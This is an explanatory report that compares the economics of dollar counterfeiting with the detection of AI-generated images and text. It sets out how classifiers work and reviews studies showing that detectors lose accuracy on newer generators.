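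In the last of their three reports, in 2006, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve estimated that one note in 10,000 was counterfeit. The new estimate is an eighth of that, but the two are not directly comparable. The 2006 estimate covered the whole world, while Judson's covers only the United States. The 2006 estimate also did not depend on an assumed lifespan, and Judson acknowledges that greater confidence in a short lifespan is one reason for the lower estimate. For the 2006 figure, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve took $15 million as the minimum for fake $100 notes, multiplied it by five to allow for fakes caught outside the Federal Reserve, and chose $50 million as a likely value between the two results. They then scaled this up to about $70 million for all denominations.

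Using the same method for both years gives a fairer comparison. The table below is based on fakes passed in the United States, with the assumptions that half of all dollars were in the country and that each fake lasted one month.

| | 2005 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes passed in the year | $56.2 million | $102 million |
| Cash in the United States | $380 billion | $1,150 billion |
| Fakes in circulation at any time | $4.7 million | $8.5 million |
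| Share of cash that is fake | 1 in 81,000 | 1 in 135,000 |

On this basis the share of fakes fell by about 40 per cent, not seven-eighths, so most of the apparent eightfold improvement comes from the change of method. Assuming a different lifespan for fakes would change both estimates in proportion and leave the percentage fall the same, unless fakes now last a shorter time than they did in 2005.

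Fakes may also last much longer when people save cash instead of spending it, because a saved note can go unchecked for years. During a financial crisis in early 1998, South Korea's government collected $1.5 billion in American notes from residents, inspected them carefully and found $264,000 in counterfeits, or 1.8 per 10,000. The Federal Reserve rightly cites this as evidence against large hidden stocks of fakes, but the rate is far higher than Judson's estimate for the United States.

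### Old and new designs side by side

A falling counterfeit rate could have other causes, so a better test compares old and new designs in circulation at the same time, when forgers had the same equipment and faced the same police. This comparison is possible because the Treasury never recalled the old notes. In the first half of 1999, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found 166 fakes per million old-design $100 notes and 20 per million of the 1996 design.

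A Federal Reserve governor called the new notes "quite successful in thwarting counterfeiters" in the press release announcing the results, the Federal Reserve and U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Efforts to Combat Global Counterfeiting Are Working* (2000).

The U.S. Treasury's second report to Congress, *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 2* (2003), extends the comparison to November 2002. The first three columns of figures give fakes per million notes of each kind. The last column can be calculated from them, because the overall rate is the average of the two designs' rates, weighted by each design's share of the notes.

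| Year | Old design | 1996 design | All $100 notes | Old design's share of notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 76.6 | 0.8 | 60.5 | 79% |
| 1997 | 158.0 | 7.6 | 66.7 | 39% |
| 1998 | 195.2 | 19.0 | 58.8 | 23% |
| 1999 | 199.5 | 27.1 | 52.1 | 15% |
| 2000 | 139.8 | 27.1 | 39.8 | 11% |
| 2001 | 200.3 | 34.8 | 48.1 | 8% |
| 2002 | 183.3 | 23.2 | 30.7 | 5% |

In 2002 the rate of counterfeits among notes of the old design was eight times the rate among notes of the new one. This gap exaggerates the benefit of the redesign for two reasons. First, forgers could choose which design to copy, and some who chose the old one because it was easier would otherwise have attempted the new one. Second, genuine old notes were disappearing quickly, partly because the Federal Reserve's overseas depots sent them back for destruction, so the rate of fakes among old notes could rise even while forgers made fewer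 fakes.

Multiplying each rate by that design's share of notes avoids the second problem. Per million $100 notes of any design, old-design fakes fell from about 60 in 1996 to 9 in 2002, while new-design fakes rose from almost none to 22. The rise offset roughly two-fifths of the fall, so the total dropped by about half.

The Federal Reserve found $6.8 million in fake $100 notes in 1996 and $4.1 million in 2004, even though it checked 78 per cent more notes in 2004. The redesign probably did more than move forgers from one design to another, though better policing and screening could account for some of the fall.

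The improvement was not steady. In 2005 the rate for $100 notes more than doubled to 44.1 per million, because near-perfect fakes had circulated in Peru for about three months and reached the Federal Reserve in deposits from there. Judson's figures skip from 2004 to 2008, so the jump does not appear in them.

### Did the 1996 design wear out?

The $100 kept its 1996 design until 2013, which makes it a useful test of whether an unchanged security feature becomes less effective. By the Federal Reserve's measure, it did not, as the counterfeit rate fell from 21.1 per million in 2004 to 12.3 in 2012. The 2013 note did not bring a sudden improvement either, since the rate was still 11.4 in 2016.

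The value of fakes passed rose by 86 per cent between 2004 and 2012, while the value of $100 notes in existence rose by 64 per cent. The ratio of the two is a rough index because the fakes include all denominations, although fake $100 notes account for about three-quarters of their value. For every million dollars of $100 notes in existence, people passed $123 in fakes in 1996 and $88 in 2004. The figure rose to $112 in 2008, then fell to $99 in 2012 and $55 in 2023.

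This looks more like the expected cycle of decay and renewal, but it does not establish that cycle, because the index would also fall if people saved more cash. Saved notes add to the total without reducing forgers' opportunities. Demand for notes grows in uncertain times, and Judson describes an enormous increase during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Policing also makes the effect of the redesigns harder to judge. The National Research Council's 2006 committee attributed the dollar's low counterfeiting rate in great part to the Secret Service. It reported that seizures of fake dollars abroad fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005, as investigators closed large operations, particularly in Colombia. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve put the 2005 figure at $37.9 million, which is still a steep fall. They also report that production and trafficking in Bulgaria declined sharply after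 2002, and think the likely reason was the Secret Service's new office in Sofia.

Public education improved at the same time. After the campaign for the coloured $20, 85 per cent of Americans recognised its features, but nobody had measured how much this reduced acceptance of fakes. Judson writes that better notes and public education were probably at least part of the reason for the decline, but that nobody can know how much each factor contributed.

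### Features that work and features that people use

Nearly 90 per cent of counterfeits of $20 and below are poor, with few or no imitated security features. Judson writes that anyone with minimal training could spot these with the naked eye, and that they pass only when the recipient barely looks at them. The better fakes of these denominations totalled less than $2 million in 2023.

Most forgers of small-denomination notes do not seriously try to imitate the watermark and colour-shifting ink, so checking for these features still exposes most of their counterfeits. The counterfeits pass because people do not check.

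The National Research Council's 2006 committee used Secret Service data to show who makes the fakes. The table gives its figures for fiscal 2005.

| How the fakes were made | Main makers | Passed in the US ($ million) | Seized in the US ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkjet printer | Hobbyists and petty criminals | 29.2 | 5.9 |
| Copier or laser printer | Hobbyists and petty criminals | 2.2 | 0.8 |
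| Offset press in the US | Professionals | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Offset press abroad | Professionals | 21.2 | 1.3 |
| Intaglio press abroad | State-sponsored makers | 1.4 | 5.1 |

The committee described hobbyists as typically young adults, perhaps 18, who print a few notes at a time, spend them personally or through friends, and keep no stockpile for the police to find. Petty criminals use much the same equipment but buy better paper and inks, and share tricks for defeating checks such as the pen that detects starch in ordinary paper. According to the Federal Reserve, someone in the mid-2000s could buy everything needed for a reasonably deceptive fake for less than $300. Inkjet printers were used by 29 of the 153 counterfeiting operations that the Secret Service closed in the United States in 1995, and by 598 of the 611 it closed in 2005. About one in five of the operations closed over five years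 involved juveniles.

The redesigns were meant to stop casual, or hobbyist, counterfeiters. The committee judged the watermark a strong deterrent to them and colour-shifting ink a good one, yet hobbyist counterfeiting had grown substantially. The committee concluded that better features alone would not make it unprofitable, and that people also had to stop accepting obvious fakes.

The committee wrote that a feature must be visible, usable and known to be useful in a shop. A cashier should be able to check it quickly in poor light, on a worn note, without a magnifying glass or a machine. People can know a feature without being able to name it. An experienced cash handler discovered the first of the near-perfect fakes because the note felt wrong, before any machine had caught one.

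Recognising a fake does not always stop it. Judson notes that some retailers can detect counterfeits but tell staff not to confront customers, because a fight in the shop could cost far more than the note. Similarly, a platform might have an accurate classifier for AI-generated content but not run it, or run it and not act on the results. Fakes would then spread even though the detection signal was intact, so a count of successful fakes is not enough to show whether the signal has decayed.

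### Why counterfeiting stays low

Good counterfeits are expensive to make. Judson and Porter learned from informal discussions with the Secret Service that a high-grade fake $100 could cost more than $50 to produce and distribute (*Estimating the Worldwide Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency*, 2003). The banknote paper is especially important, because cashiers and bank tellers often rely on touch. Distribution is also difficult. A bank or shop that has accepted one batch of fakes will probably be more careful next time, so the forger has to keep finding new victims.

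A simple inequality shows how these costs interact. A forger expects to profit from a note if

$$pV > c + L$$

where *V* is its face value, *p* the chance of passing it, *c* the cost of making and distributing it, and *L* the expected cost of punishment. Suppose a high-grade fake costs $50. Even without any risk of punishment, the forger has to pass more than half of the $100 notes to make a profit. At the same cost, a fake $20 would lose money even if every one passed. This helps explain why almost all of the best fakes are $100 notes.

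By contrast, if an inkjet fake costs $1, a forger who ignores the risk of punishment needs to pass only one $20 note in twenty to break even. A new security feature raises *c* only for forgers who imitate it. It can deter the rest only by reducing *p*, which requires recipients to check for it. The police raise *L*, and the 2006 committee suggested advertising the Secret Service's conviction rate of more than 90 per cent to deter hobbyists.

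Yvan Lengwiler's *A Model of Money Counterfeits* (1997) adds the issuer's decision about how much to spend on its notes. In the Federal Reserve's summary, the model has only two stable outcomes, in which counterfeits either take over or remain very rare. The higher a note's face value and the cost of counterfeiting it, the more likely the issuer is to pay for a better note and keep counterfeiting close to zero.

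The Federal Reserve argued that the dollar must be in the low-counterfeiting state because otherwise people around the world would not want it. That is reasonable, but the model does little to explain why a small amount of counterfeiting persists. People passed about $100 million in counterfeits in 2023, most of them $100 notes, despite decades of investment in better designs.

The effort recipients put into checking notes may explain why counterfeiting is rare. Judson cites early work by the economists Lones Smith and Elena Quercioli (2003), who published *The Economics of Counterfeiting* in 2015. Their model predicts little counterfeiting, especially when notes are easy to check, as newer designs are.

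People may still not bother to check their notes because, by a rough calculation, checking costs more than it saves. Judson estimates that one or two in every 100,000 $20 notes are fake, so accepting a $20 without looking costs a shop an expected 0.02 to 0.04 cents. If the cashier earns $15 an hour, one second of checking costs about 0.4 cents, at least ten times as much. While fakes are this rare, it is sensible to ignore the security features, though this can let a few poorly made fakes pass.

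If fakes become more common, the expected loss from not checking rises, so cashiers look harder. The chance that a fake passes, *p*, then falls, and forgery becomes less profitable. This feedback limits counterfeiting without a new design, but only while a closer look can still expose a fake. Once it can't, a suspicious shopkeeper can only refuse the note. Likewise, greater suspicion helps people spot AI-generated pictures only if there is still a difference to find.

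### When Canadian shops refused $100 notes

In the early 2000s, as many as 11 per cent of Canadian merchants stopped accepting $100 notes when counterfeits of the denomination reached 300 per million, according to a Bank of Canada finding reported by the National Research Council.

At that rate, 99.97 per cent of the notes were genuine. But the expected loss on each $100 note was 3 cents, enough to pay for about seven seconds of checking at the wage used above. A merchant who refused every $100 note turned away more than 3,300 genuine ones for each fake, so confidence in a currency can evidently weaken while fakes are still rare.

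The committee also quoted an estimate of 1,000 counterfeits per million for Canadian notes as a whole, compared with 160 for the British pound, 65 for the euro and 5 for the US dollar. These figures came from a presentation by an employee of De La Rue, a banknote printer, and may not all measure the same thing. The American figure matches the rate at which the Federal Reserve found fakes in the notes it checked in 2002, after shops and banks had removed most of the fakes. The Treasury and Federal Reserve estimated that there were about 100 fakes per million notes in circulation, which is still only a tenth of the Canadian rate.

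Canadian shops and members of the public were already catching 78 per cent of the counterfeits found. Canada also had better evidence than the United States that teaching people to check notes helps. A Bank of Canada official told the committee in 2005 that education had dramatically reduced acceptance of counterfeits among people who handled cash.

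## How do classifiers recognise AI-generated content, and how much do they lose on newer generators?

Classifier developers have to discover how AI-generated content differs from genuine content, usually by having a program compare many thousands of examples of each. The program can find only the differences present in those examples, and the output of a new generator may not show them.

### From examples to a verdict

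In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) built detectors to tell paintings by people from AI imitations. The detectors are simple enough to describe in full.

1. **Collect examples.** They took 35,000 human paintings in ten styles and 70,000 imitations, half from the generator Latent Diffusion and half from Stable Diffusion 2.1.
2. **Turn each picture into numbers.** A neural network that others had already trained on general image tasks converted each picture into a list of between 512 and 2,048 numbers, called features.
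3. **Learn to separate the two groups.** A program adjusted one weight per feature until the imitations scored high and the human paintings low.
4. **Set a threshold.** The researchers tried 99 thresholds on 15,000 further pictures, kept the one that gave the best average accuracy on the two groups, and did not change it again.

To judge a new picture with features **x**, the detector multiplies them by the learned weights **w**, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

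$$z = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b, \qquad p_{\text{AI}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The detector flags the picture if the score reaches the threshold, which was between 0.50 and 0.58 for the five detectors in the study.

Other classifiers differ mainly in the second and third steps. Some developers train the whole network instead of only the final weights. Others skip the training and rely on a single measurement that they expect to differ between genuine and generated items.

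### Cues in images

One group of cues lies in an image's frequencies. A Fourier transform breaks a picture down into waves of light and dark, from broad to very fine, and measures the strength of each. Many generators first produce a small grid of numbers, then enlarge it in stages (upsampling). A common method spreads each number over a small patch of the larger grid. Where neighbouring patches overlap, some pixels receive more than others at regular intervals, which leaves a faint checkerboard in the picture. The pattern is too faint to see, but it appears in the Fourier transform as isolated peaks.

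The checkerboard pattern in AI-generated images resembles the false bands that digital copiers add to fine-line patterns on banknotes, since both are regular patterns that the machine produces unintentionally. The checkerboard is most typical of generative adversarial networks. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, sometimes leave similar but subtler traces. Compressing, blurring or resizing a picture can weaken or erase these traces.

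The detector DIRE uses a different kind of cue, reconstruction error. It adds noise to a picture with a diffusion model, uses the same model to remove the noise, and compares the result with the original. A picture made by a diffusion model tends to return almost unchanged, because it contains only what such a model can produce, while a photograph loses details that the model cannot recreate. The method is slow because each check requires many rounds of noise removal.

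Many recent detectors start from the features of large pretrained vision models, as Thakur and colleagues did. The choice of model strongly affects how well a detector works on new generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) trained the same small classifier on the features of each of eight such models and tested it on five generators absent from the training data. The average AUC was 0.988 with DINOv3, which learned from images alone by matching different views of the same picture. It was 0.881 with CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, and 0.691 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from video.

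Finally, an operator can ask a general-purpose model that handles both images and text whether a picture is real. Such a model can flag an implausible scene even when the pixels show no obvious flaws.

### Cues in text

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from a list of probabilities, and it tends to choose likely ones. A detector can therefore run a text through a language model and measure how predictable the wording is. A common measure is perplexity:

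$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of words and *p* is the probability the model assigned to each word given the words before it. The perplexity is 10 if every word had a probability of one in ten, and 50 if every word had a probability of one in fifty. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, though a person who writes in stock phrases also scores low. The detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT refine this by comparing a text's likelihood under different language models.

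Detectors can instead learn style from examples, as the painting detectors do and as Pangram, the best-known commercial text detector, does. A simple version counts words, since each language model overuses some and underuses others. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports tests of detectors that use interpretable features of this kind. They came close to the best published accuracy when the training and test texts came from the same collection, but lost much of that accuracy on other subjects and other generators.

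### Six detectors on three years of pictures from X

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides the closest match to the Federal Reserve's long series on counterfeits. It uses 10,866 images labelled as AI-generated, posted on the social network X between 2023 and 2025. All come from posts with Community Notes, which are corrections that users attach to misleading posts. It adds an equal number of genuine images from posts with false captions, matched by year.

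They then ran six detectors on all the images without retraining. Three were specialised image classifiers. SPAI looks for abnormal frequency patterns, RINE uses features from the intermediate layers of a pretrained vision model, and B-Free was trained with a method meant to stop detectors learning accidental differences between real and AI-generated images. The other three were general-purpose models, Gemma 3, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini, which had to label each image "AI" or "real".

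The true positive rates of all six fell by roughly 16 to 36 percentage points between early 2023 and late 2025. The table shows four of them as percentages, with the false positive rate over the whole period.

| Detector | True positive rate, early 2023 | True positive rate, late 2025 | False positive rate, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.69 | 39.34 | 30.54 |
| B-Free | 70.66 | 41.73 | 27.81 |
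| Gemma 3 | 82.15 | 62.22 | 31.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.12 | 45.67 | 21.16 |

The detectors had become worse at catching fakes, but their false positive rates on genuine pictures stayed fairly stable. The worked example of decay follows the same pattern.

But the false positive rates, though stable, were very high. Even GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest, flagged 15 per cent of the genuine images. RINE's accuracy in late 2025 was 54 per cent. If half the images from that period were fake, RINE flagged about 39 per cent of the fakes and 31 per cent of the genuine images, which is little better than flagging at random. None of the six detectors could have served as an automatic filter in 2025, and most would have been poor ones in 2023.

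The specialised detectors and the general-purpose models often failed on different pictures. All three specialised detectors missed a clean-looking image of the pope with a rainbow flag. The general-purpose models flagged it, presumably because the scene was unlikely. The specialised detectors correctly classified an image of former President Biden in a plausible scene, which the general-purpose models got wrong.

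### How far to trust the decline on X

One weakness is the labels, which are based on volunteers' notes, so the test contains only fakes that somebody noticed. The researchers sorted the notes with keyword searches and Gemma 3, which was itself one of the detectors tested, although for the sorting it could also read the post and the note. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91 per cent of the labels on AI-generated images.

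Label errors explain little of RINE's decline. Wrong labels lower every detector's measured score, but a constant share of them cannot make the score fall over time. By a rough calculation, about four-fifths of the images labelled "AI-generated" from late 2025 would have to be genuine to produce the whole decline.

Compression explains the low scores overall better than it explains the decline. X compresses uploaded images, and many have already passed through other services, which damages the fine traces that specialised detectors need. This would lower scores in every year, and would cause a decline only if later images were damaged more.

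Two other problems could exaggerate the decline. The general-purpose models were trained on web data that may include some of the test images or close copies. Older images had more time to spread, so this overlap would raise scores most for the pictures from 2023. The kinds of fakes people post may also have changed. One fake that most of the detectors missed looked like a damaged historical photograph, and a rise in such pictures would lower the scores even if nobody had released a new generator. Chrysidis and colleagues did not break the results down by generator, so they could not separate the effect of newer generators from that of changing content.

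### The same subjects from a newer generator

Thakur and colleagues removed most of these uncertainties by changing only the generator. They set aside 10,000 human paintings that the detectors had never seen and used a captioning program to describe each one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a different internal design from the two generators used in training, then produced a new picture from each painting's description, title and style. The fakes therefore matched the genuine paintings in subject and style.

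The five detectors differed only in the pretrained network that supplied the features. The table compares their results on the old generators and the new one, with the threshold unchanged. The first two pairs of figures are percentages.

| Network | True positive rate, old → new | False positive rate, old → new | AUC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.7 → 56.8 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 1.000 → 0.966 |
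| ConvNeXt | 97.3 → 55.6 | 2.7 → 2.7 | 0.996 → 0.926 |
| EfficientNet | 94.8 → 47.5 | 4.4 → 4.3 | 0.990 → 0.880 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2 → 46.2 | 3.5 → 3.7 | 0.994 → 0.878 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.9 → 41.9 | 7.7 → 8.2 | 0.978 → 0.796 |

Every detector's true positive rate fell by 42 to 51 percentage points, while the false positive rates barely changed. Nobody had tried to deceive the detectors, so a forger could have achieved the same drop just by switching to a newer program that anyone could download.

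The loss depended heavily on artistic style. On average, the detectors caught 76 per cent of the new fakes imitating Ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints with flat colours and bold outlines), but only 34 per cent of those imitating Realism.

The researchers used basic detectors, training only the final weights and not adding compressed or altered copies of the pictures to make the detectors more robust. They also tested only one new generator. The experiment shows that a detector can score near-perfectly on known generators and still miss almost half the output of a new one, but not that this loss is typical.

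### Why the AUC can hold while the detector fails

The CLIP detector missed 43 per cent of the new fakes, yet its AUC was still 0.966. This is possible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the true positive rate is the share of fakes that score above the threshold. Suppose that genuine paintings score below 0.1, old fakes score above 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. Half of a new generator's pictures score around 0.7 and half around 0.3. Every fake still scores higher than every genuine painting, so the AUC is 1, but the detector misses the half of the new fakes that score around 0.3.

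In this example the detector can still separate fakes from genuine paintings and needs only a lower threshold. The operator cannot know that without a sample of the new generator's output, because the scores of genuine paintings have not changed. A drop in the AUC is more serious, because the scores of fakes and genuine items then overlap more and no threshold separates them cleanly. ResNet-18's AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.796, so a new threshold would have recovered only part of its loss.

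The AUC can also overstate how well a detector would work in practice, because it averages the true positive rate over every possible false positive rate. That includes rates nobody would accept, such as flagging half of all genuine items.

### A detector that holds up better

The best recent results for images come from FOX, a detector by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. It combines DINOv3 features with a small trained classifier, and a separate language model explains the verdict but cannot change it. FOX had an average AUC of 0.961 on 33 generators absent from its training data, and 0.934 on the 14 newest, released after December 2024.

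These averages overlap because the 33 generators include the 14 newest. The table separates those 14 from the 19 earlier ones, using averages calculated from the published results. It also compares the original releases of three detectors with versions that Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained on the same data as FOX.

| Detector | AUC, 19 earlier generators | AUC, 14 newest generators |
|---|---|---|
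| FOX | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| B-Free, as released | 0.965 | 0.863 |
| B-Free, retrained | 0.937 | 0.888 |
| SPAI, as released | 0.862 | 0.691 |
| SPAI, retrained | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| RINE, as released | 0.685 | 0.441 |
| RINE, retrained | 0.870 | 0.837 |

The released versions support the findings from X. All three did much worse on the newest generators, and RINE's score fell below 0.5, which means it usually scored the genuine photograph higher than the fake. The retrained versions' scores fell far less, and SPAI's did not fall at all.

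The training data helps to explain this. Of the 360,000 generated images used to train FOX and retrain the others, 98.4 per cent came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model launched in December 2024. The rest came from an image editor called ICEdit and from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. Gemini 2.0 Flash is newer than most of the 19 earlier generators and older than most of the 14 newest, so there is no particular reason to expect a detector trained mainly on its images to do better on the older generators. SPAI's flat result shows that a detector can work equally well on generators older and newer than its training data, but not that a detector trained in 2022 would still work in 2026.

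Some of the test generators were also related to those used in training. The newest group includes GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, a later Gemini image model. On the other hand, most of the training images were edited photographs, while most of the test images were wholly generated, which should have made the test harder.

FOX's decline was also abrupt, and it came mostly from one generator, FLUX.2 Klein, on which its AUC was 0.536, barely above guessing. Without it, FOX's average on the newest group would be 0.965, close to its result on the earlier ones. An older detector, DeFake, had an AUC of 0.865 on the same images, so they did contain a usable signal. A good average gives an operator little protection if forgers can choose the one generator whose images the detector can't reliably identify.

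The results at a fixed threshold are also much less impressive than the AUC. Giakoumoglou and colleagues report accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, using equal numbers of fakes and genuine photographs for most generators. FOX was 99.8 per cent accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.3 with the same genuine photographs, so it wrongly flagged at most about half a per cent of them. This makes it possible to work out the share of each generator's fakes that it caught.

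| Generator | AUC | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | Implied true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 1.000 | 99.8% | over 99% |
| Midjourney 7 | 0.966 | 79.2% | 58–59% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.949 | 72.9% | 46% |
| Firefly | 0.900 | 58.7% | 17–18% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 0.536 | 53.8% | 8% |

FOX missed more than half of the images from GPT-Image-1.5 despite an AUC of 0.949. It missed more than four-fifths of those from Adobe's Firefly, one of the earlier generators. The researchers attribute the Firefly result to badly calibrated scores and describe calibration on unfamiliar generators as an open problem. FOX's results are strong evidence that a detection signal can survive several generations of image models, but weaker evidence that a detector left at its original setting will keep catching their images.

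### Text detectors from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI released a detector for its GPT-2 language model in 2019 and claimed it was 95 per cent accurate, but later evaluations found much lower accuracy. In 2023 the company released a classifier for text from newer models and withdrew it the same year for poor accuracy. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts this history and notes that commercial detectors remained in high demand.

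Some detectors had improved a great deal by March 2025. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025) describes a test that month of six detectors on text from DeepSeek, then a new Chinese language model. Two scored extremely low and a third scored around 60 per cent. The researchers said those three, which included the GPT-2 detector, needed updating. The three best were then tested on text from DeepSeek's reasoning mode, where Copyleaks scored 99.7 per cent, QuillBot 95.4 per cent and GPTZero 94.1 per cent. That final round used only 49 samples, and all three did notably worse after a paraphrasing tool reworded the text.

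An old detector can therefore fail on a new model while a maintained one succeeds, so the generator's age alone does not determine whether detection works. *LLMTrace* (2025) compares results on up to 29 generators by release date, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that were correct. One of its two detectors scored higher on newer generators, by 0.109 for each later year of release, and the other showed no significant trend. The researchers suspected the training data was responsible, because it contained many texts from recent commercial models and few from the small, older ones.

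Results for DNA-GPT, a detector that was not trained on any particular generator, are similarly mixed. According to *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, DNA-GPT's AUC on short stories was 0.83 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for the later GPT-4o, but 0.91 for a small DeepSeek model.

### Sudden collapses between language models

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the most systematic test of successive language models in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts of scientific papers published before ChatGPT existed and had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. The versions dated from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model reduced the abstract to a list of key points, then wrote a new abstract from the list.

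The researchers trained detectors on different sets of model versions and set every threshold to flag 1 per cent of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version they were judging caught a median of 99.9 per cent of its text. But a new model's text usually arrives before anyone has trained a detector on it, so the researchers also tested each version with a detector trained only on the same company's earlier versions.

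| New version | Company | Caught by a detector trained on earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 26.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer | Meta | 3.8% |

For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, the detector still caught more than 85 per cent. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. Detection stayed high for years and then collapsed at a single release, rather than declining steadily with each one.

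Detectors that the researchers never updated also varied widely in how well they worked on later models. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6 per cent of the rewrites from any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86 per cent of rewrites from the much later Qwen3.8.

Detectors also failed on models older than the ones they were trained on. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest models, all versions of GPT-5.6, caught at most 0.2 per cent of the rewrites by GPT-4. If newer models differed from older ones only by being closer to human writing, these detectors should have caught GPT-4's rewrites easily. The newer models write differently from the older ones, but in this test they were not harder to detect for detectors trained on them. Banknotes offer no close parallel, because a better copier produces notes closer to the genuine article,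 whereas here the fakes have changed without getting closer to human writing.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested version 3.3.2 of Pangram, which conferences and journals use to screen submissions. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. It labelled between 6.5 per cent (GPT-5) and 79.8 per cent (Muse-Glimmer) of AI rewrites as fully human, and this share was not significantly related to the model's release date. Pangram retired this version on 30 September 2026, shortly after the test.

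The type of writing can affect detection as much as the generator does. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested detectors on mathematical papers, where formulas leave a writer less choice of words. Working from text extracted from the page, the newer Pangram 4 caught only 32 per cent of the proofs written by leading models. It caught 66 per cent when the researchers reset its threshold to allow one false alarm per thousand human passages. Their own detector, which reads an image of the page and so keeps the layout of the formulas, caught 92 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. Pangram therefore missed many of the proofs because its original threshold was strict, and most of the rest because of lost formatting and a lack of training on mathematics.

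### When the newest models do the detecting

The strongest evidence that text detection need not decay appeared in December 2026. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose language models, without special training for the task or web access, whether a person or an AI had written a given text. In a collection of more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

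Newer models are better at this. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, released in 2024, judged the authorship of the prose correctly 55 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94 per cent. The newest models could also tell some companies' models apart, so recent language models evidently still have recognisable styles. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model exceeded 35 per cent for texts from eight other companies.

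The models might have seen some of the test documents during training. To check, the researchers tested them on 200 stories published or generated after their training had ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction. They also compared the models with Pangram on 1,000 news articles published after all the models had been released, and agreement was 93 to 98 per cent. The news test is less convincing because nobody knew who had really written the articles and one of the researchers works for Pangram.

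The two studies tested Pangram on different kinds of text, which is why these results seem to conflict with its failures on scientific abstracts. Pangram scored 97 per cent on texts in which an AI supplied both the ideas and the words. Nakajima and Mizuno tested it on texts in which an AI had reworded a person's ideas. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on reworded texts, because it uses a different definition of AI editing. In their study, the leading general-purpose models caught only 77 to 81 per cent of these texts, compared with at least 95 per cent of the fully generated ones. The rewritten abstracts were still detectable, since a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97 per cent of them.

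A better copier doesn't help a shopkeeper spot counterfeit notes, but with text, the same advance that produces a better generator can also produce a better detector. The images from X give a weaker hint of this. The general-purpose models had higher overall accuracy than all three specialised detectors but, like those detectors, missed more of the newer fakes than of the older ones.

### Video and audio

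A detector made for photographs can examine a video one frame at a time. Giakoumoglou and colleagues included images from three recent video generators in their tests. FOX had an AUC of 0.993 on OpenAI's Sora 2, 0.993 on Google's Veo 3 and 0.999 on Alibaba's Wan 2.5. RINE, as released, scored between 0.32 and 0.35 on the same three, so the gap between an old detector and a recent one is at least as wide as for pictures. Single frames leave out anything that depends on movement, such as the pulse in a face, and detectors that rely on movement may decay at a different rate.

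Audio detectors follow the same four steps but rely on the traces a voice synthesizer leaves in sound. *DetectZoo* covers them alongside detectors for text and images. Neither Chrysidis and colleagues nor Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested recordings, so their figures are a poor guide to how well an old detector would recognise a newly cloned voice.

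## Why do classifiers lose accuracy, and can the loss become permanent?

Retraining a classifier on newer examples repairs some losses of accuracy much better than others. It may be enough if the artefacts have changed, but it may not help much if too few remain to detect. A new generator may leave different artefacts from older ones, or fewer of them. Sharing and recompression can erase artefacts that were in the original file, and people can alter content on purpose to avoid detection.

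### Four causes of decay

Lost accuracy is easiest to repair when the cause is that newer generators leave different artefacts. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), by Jia, Yuan and colleagues, observes that early image detectors often recognised one production method more reliably than AI generation in general. One detector in the review, FreDect, was released in 2020 and examines an image's frequencies. It averaged 78.9 per cent accuracy on ForenSynths, a collection from the same year, but 41.2 per cent on GenImage, a 2023 collection made mostly with diffusion models.

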